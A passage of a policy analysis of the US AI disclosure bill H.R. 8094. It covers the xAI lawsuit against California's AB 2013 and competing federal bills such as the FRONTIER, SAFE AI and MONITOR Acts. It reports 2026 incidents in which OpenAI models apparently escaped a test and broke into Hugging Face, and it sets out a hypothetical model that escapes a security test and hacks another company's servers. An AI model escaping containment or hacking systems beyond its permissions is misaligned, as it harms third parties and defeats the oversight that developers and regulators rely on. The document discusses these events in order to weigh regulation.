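Other parts of the bill would be more exposed to legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. The sources of the training data, the supported languages and the computing power are facts. A model's "foreseen limitations or risks" are partly a matter of opinion, and so is whether an answer about elections or law enforcement is "harmful". The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risk of children seeing harmful content, because the reports required companies to give opinions. It also blocked one that made social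 media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

Opponents could also use the sponsors' own statements against the bill. xAI argued that AB 2013 was an attempt to influence what its models say, and quoted a passage about bias in training data. Bernal gave this little weight because the passage came from a labour federation, not from a legislator or the law itself. But Beyer himself gave potential bias as a reason for H.R. 8094, and a developer could quote him to argue that Congress wanted to change models' answers. Supporters could reply that the bill would help users notice bias without requiring developers to remove it or change their models in any other way.

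The FTC could write the rules to avoid some of this risk. The judges who blocked the social media law suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies. By the same reasoning, asking a developer to publish its current policy on election questions would be less risky than asking it to assess which answers might do harm.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It says they are valuable because rivals don't know them, and that it restricts access to them even among its own staff. It argues that publication would destroy their value and that California offers no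 payment. In its motion, the company gives the example of legal data. Many developers might use the websites of federal and state courts, but one that also thought of using Justia, a legal information site, could gain an advantage that it would lose once rivals learned of the source.

Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too abstract. The company admitted that many developers' datasets overlap. It did not say that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI may be able to strengthen its claim with more specific evidence, which it could ask the court to keep secret.

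xAI would also have to explain why its competitors managed to comply. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published general summaries without suing. If California accepts those, xAI will need to show that publishing a similar summary would harm it more than it harmed them. Accepting vague summaries would help California defend the law but would also make the law less useful.

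A developer would have a harder time using this argument to block H.R. 8094. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the company could not reasonably expect secrecy for pesticide data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency after Congress had made clear that the agency might disclose it. Similarly, a developer that built a model after the FTC issued its rules would know in advance what it had to publish. The argument would be stronger for a model that was already on the market by then. Sokhansanj makes the same point about AB 2013, which applies to models released as far back as 2022.

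The remedy is also different. Someone whose property the federal government takes can normally sue for compensation afterwards, and the Court held in *Monsanto* that this usually rules out an order blocking the law. A developer with a real trade secret might therefore have to publish it first and seek compensation later. Congress could largely avoid these claims by letting developers redact trade secrets, as California's SB 53 does.

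### Vagueness

xAI's complaint about vagueness would probably be weaker against the federal bill. The company objected that AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level summary" or "dataset". Bernal replied that a list of twelve topics follows the first phrase, and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. "Sufficiently detailed summary" in H.R. 8094 is no clearer on its face, but the FTC would have to write rules and guidance before any developer could face a penalty. If those rules only repeated the phrase, the objection would regain much of its force.

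California's supporters expect it to win the appeal but worry about the consequences of a loss. MacKenzie put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low" in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. He warned that a California defeat could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency" for Congress as well as the states. Legislators could respond to a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness by allowing redactions or adding definitions, but a broad ruling that the First Amendment requires strict scrutiny would be much harder to address by redrafting.

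### Is disclosure enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed H.R. 8094 in March 2026. In September it signed a letter asking Senate leaders for much more than the bill (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter doesn't mention the bill. Its signatories include 20 organisations, among them Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. They cite that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, as evidence that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic risks. They argue that transparency "will continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding ...".

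The signatories say that a federal law should, at a minimum, have the government rather than companies set mandatory safety standards, require independent audits of advanced models, and let states go further than Congress. H.R. 8094 would meet only the last of these conditions, because it has no clause preempting state law but also no safety standard or audit requirement.

The group's two positions are compatible because the letter mainly criticises voluntary transparency, which goes only as far as companies allow, whereas H.R. 8094 would make disclosure compulsory. The bill also covers everyday matters such as health advice and loan decisions, which safety standards for the most advanced models might not address. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on the brief supporting California, told Transformer that transparency is a minimum for AI governance and does not rule out further measures.

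Supporters could also argue that disclosure has to come first, because a regulator can't write sensible safety standards without knowing how developers build and test their models. That is a good argument for disclosure in general, but H.R. 8094 would provide little of the information a regulator needs to write those standards. The incidents that prompted the letter involved unreleased models, and California already collects more information about such models under SB 53 than the FTC probably would under the bill.

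The safety groups worry more that Congress might pass a weak federal law and override stronger state laws in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked senators in its letter not to do this. If Congress added a broad preemption clause to H.R. 8094, the group would have to choose between keeping its endorsement of the bill and holding to the conditions in its letter.

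## What has become of the bill, and which federal proposals compete with it?

H.R. 8094 has made almost no progress since its introduction. At the end of August, the bill's congressional record listed only its introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee, both on 26 March 2026. It listed no hearing, vote or markup (the meeting where a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it to the full House). Two of the three original sponsors, Jacobs and Beyer, have since drafted a much stronger bill that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model.

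### Why the bill will probably lapse

When Fitzpatrick signed on in early April, H.R. 8094 had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but it did not get a hearing over the following months. Even AI bills with committee approval stalled. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

As of 5 December, the bill had 29 days, including the holidays, to become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. House leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote if two-thirds of the members voting will support it, and either chamber could add the text to a larger bill. Both routes are unlikely for a bill that has had so little attention, so H.R. 8094 will almost certainly lapse, as the 2023 version did. Any member of the new House could reintroduce the same text, even if some of the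 original sponsors have left.

### How the incidents of summer 2026 changed the debate

When Beyer introduced the bill, a disclosure law looked like a realistic next step for Congress. Bloomberg Government reported in April that lawmakers were considering a wider AI package for later in the year, and H.R. 8094 could have become part of it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. A published summary of their training data would not have stopped them, because disclosure mainly helps people decide whether to use a model on the market, and these models were still being tested.

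Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI, and pushed for a September markup, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

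The Senate had several proposals by the middle of that month. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators told Stanciuc's publication that none of the bills was moving.

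The statements of H.R. 8094's sponsors show the change most clearly. In March, Jacobs called transparency the first step towards detecting harms. In November, she complained that AI developers were still regulating themselves even though their systems "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cited "recent AI incidents" as a reason for urgency. Jacobs' November statement and Beyer's are both in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

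Some members of Congress were already considering measures beyond disclosure before the Hugging Face attack, although the incidents sped up this change. A House draft from early June included independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess how well a developer controls catastrophic risks. A few days before that draft, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

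### The AI Systems Transparency Act

The bill most similar to H.R. 8094 is the AI Systems Transparency Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma. According to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), it would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The senators announced it on 24 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, so disclosure still had bipartisan support.

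Britt and Schatz both signed the December 2025 letter asking AI companies for better model and system cards, and their bill looks like an attempt to turn that request into law. Britt presents the bill as both a safety and a transparency measure in her news release, which Targeted News Service carried on 28 September.

Choosing the FTC would give the Senate bill some of the same strengths and weaknesses as H.R. 8094. Congress would probably want to merge the two bills, because if it passed them separately, the FTC might have to run two sets of AI disclosure rules for some of the same companies.

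### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main House proposal began as a much larger draft. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

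On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove that clause, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. The sponsors spent seven weeks on feedback and narrowed the clause, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They then introduced the part of the draft on the Commerce Department as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it on 23 July to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which also has H.R. 8094, and to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

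A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and receive the reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers of developer, and each higher tier would also have the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new frontier model; reports of serious incidents |
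| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A public safety framework; an annual audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

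The two spending tests would keep companies like the small landlord-letter firm out of the upper tiers, and the lowest tier applies only to companies that train models. The FRONTIER Act therefore avoids the confusion in H.R. 8094 over firms that build products on someone else's model.

#### What developers would disclose

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the report on each new model would include its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. This list is close to the one in California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's list overlaps with parts of H.R. 8094's items on purposes and risks, languages, and testing, but omits that bill's items on the sources and size of the training data, the handling of users' conversations, computing power, and performance on subjects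 such as health or loans. A developer that complied with the FRONTIER Act would still have to do most of the work H.R. 8094 requires.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets, but they would have to keep the redacted information for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. H.R. 8094 has none of these provisions.

Penalties would be higher too, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that failed to publish a required report for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, compared with at most $5,308,800 under H.R. 8094. State attorneys general could sue if they had opted in to receive the federal reports.

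#### Which models it would miss

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act defines frontier models solely by the compute threshold. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the act would not require it to publish reports on those models. H.R. 8094 would cover them, because a company with one covered model would have to report on every foundation model it provides.

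The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, which rules out the change to 10^25 that Anthropic has recommended.

#### The power to halt a model

The FRONTIER Act's biggest addition to a disclosure law is the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company uses only internally. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and may issue a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
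2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. To go further, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order.
3. The final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

The Secretary could act on a catastrophic risk before anyone had been hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

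The power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any agency that now relies on another law to do this would lose that option.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the July text "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong means of enforcement attached. That description fits, because most of the text is about frameworks, reports and audits, and the government could not use the emergency power to stop a model just for being worse than its rivals.

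The standard for the independent assessments is also loose. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor thought that a model would speed up the search for new medicines but also carried a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. The assessor would have to consider the size and probability of both, but the text gives no method for comparing them. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions because one expected more from the medical research.

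#### State laws and Trahan's revision

The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targeted. California's AB 2013 would probably have survived, because it requires a summary of training data, which is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

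Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had endorsed H.R. 8094, preferred the July text to the June draft but still objected to its effect on state laws. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Six months earlier, the proposal would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte, formerly the Republican co-lead, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

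### The SAFE AI Act

Jacobs and Beyer have also proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, this time with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Beyer's release on Targeted News Service calls it the boldest and most comprehensive AI safety legislation so far. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main House and Senate bills on frontier AI.

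Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

The draft goes furthest in regulating the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers address the concern that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can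 check them.

Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the draft SAFE AI Act is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the President signed both the SAFE AI Act and H.R. 8094 on 1 March 2027, developers' duties under H.R. 8094 could begin by the end of May 2028, three months before most of the SAFE AI Act applied. The delay may be reasonable for a new regulator that has to hire people able to test frontier models, but developers can release new models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart.

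#### Would it replace H.R. 8094?

The SAFE AI Act would probably overlap with H.R. 8094 without replacing it. Its outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and "increased transparency from frontier labs". If that transparency covers risks and tests, it would fit with the fourth and seventh items in H.R. 8094. But the accompanying release does not mention training data, users' conversations or the FTC, and the sponsors' stated concerns are public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. The SAFE AI Act therefore seems less likely than H.R. 8094 to make a chatbot company disclose whether it keeps users' health questions.

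The two bills also differ in their regulators and in the models they cover. SAFE applies to frontier models, while H.R. 8094 would also apply to a popular chatbot with modest abilities. Congress could combine them in one law, with Commerce testing the most dangerous models and the FTC handling public disclosures. Developers would then have to report some information twice, such as a model's known risks, unless Congress chose one agency to receive it.

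### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time as the SAFE draft appeared. His bill would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. Independent organisations would do the evaluations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test the models.

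According to Hashim and colleagues, licensing would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach permanent. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The executive branch has therefore gone further than H.R. 8094 in some respects, but an Act of Congress would still matter because a later president could drop an informal policy much more easily.

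Companies are proposing bills too. On 16 October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Regulator | Main duties for developers | Can the government block a model? | Effect on state laws |
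|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | FTC | Disclose training data, risks, test results and computing power | No | No override clause |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report incidents; undergo audits | Yes, by temporary emergency order | Overrides state rules in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
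| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Department | Meet government safety standards and accept government testing; report incidents | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Undergo independent evaluation and get approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model escapes a security test before release and breaks into another company's servers.

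Under H.R. 8094, the developer would not have to tell anyone about the escape. If it later sold the model, it would have to describe the risks it foresaw and its procedures for handling incidents, and it might mention the escape in that description. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the loss of control to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend internal use if the escape indicated an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither rule would apply if the model had taken only 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

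The SAFE AI Act would be the most likely to help before the escape, because government evaluators would examine the model before the company used it internally. It might still not prevent the escape, since this model got out during a test. The hacked company could probably seek compensation under the liability rules. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply at release, after the damage was done, but the regulator could count the escape against the developer when deciding whether to license the model.

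### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections and will take control in January. They will then decide which bills House committees take up, which should help Beyer and Jacobs's ideas. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of the deal between Trahan and Obernolte. H.R. 8094 could contribute the consumer part of such a framework, but its sponsors would have to persuade colleagues to spend time on training data and loan decisions while other members are asking for powers to halt models.

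A narrow disclosure bill is easier to agree on because it needs no new regulator, no government testers and no decision about which models are too dangerous to release. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republican support will matter even under Democratic control. Both H.R. 8094 and the Senate's disclosure bill have had Republican support. The three frontier bills have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

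President Trump would also have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. In March the White House wanted a federal law to override many state AI laws, which H.R. 8094 would not do. None of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws either. The administration now favours more control over AI releases than it did in the spring, which may make it more open to federal requirements, but it could still insist that a bill override state laws before Trump signs it.

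The SAFE AI Act has a practical advantage over H.R. 8094 because it is still a discussion draft, with no legislative progress to lose when this Congress ends. Its sponsors can introduce a revised text in January, when H.R. 8094 would have to start again. To be signed by 1 March 2027, the date in the earlier examples, H.R. 8094 would then have to pass both chambers within eight weeks, so developers' first duties would probably begin later than May 2028.
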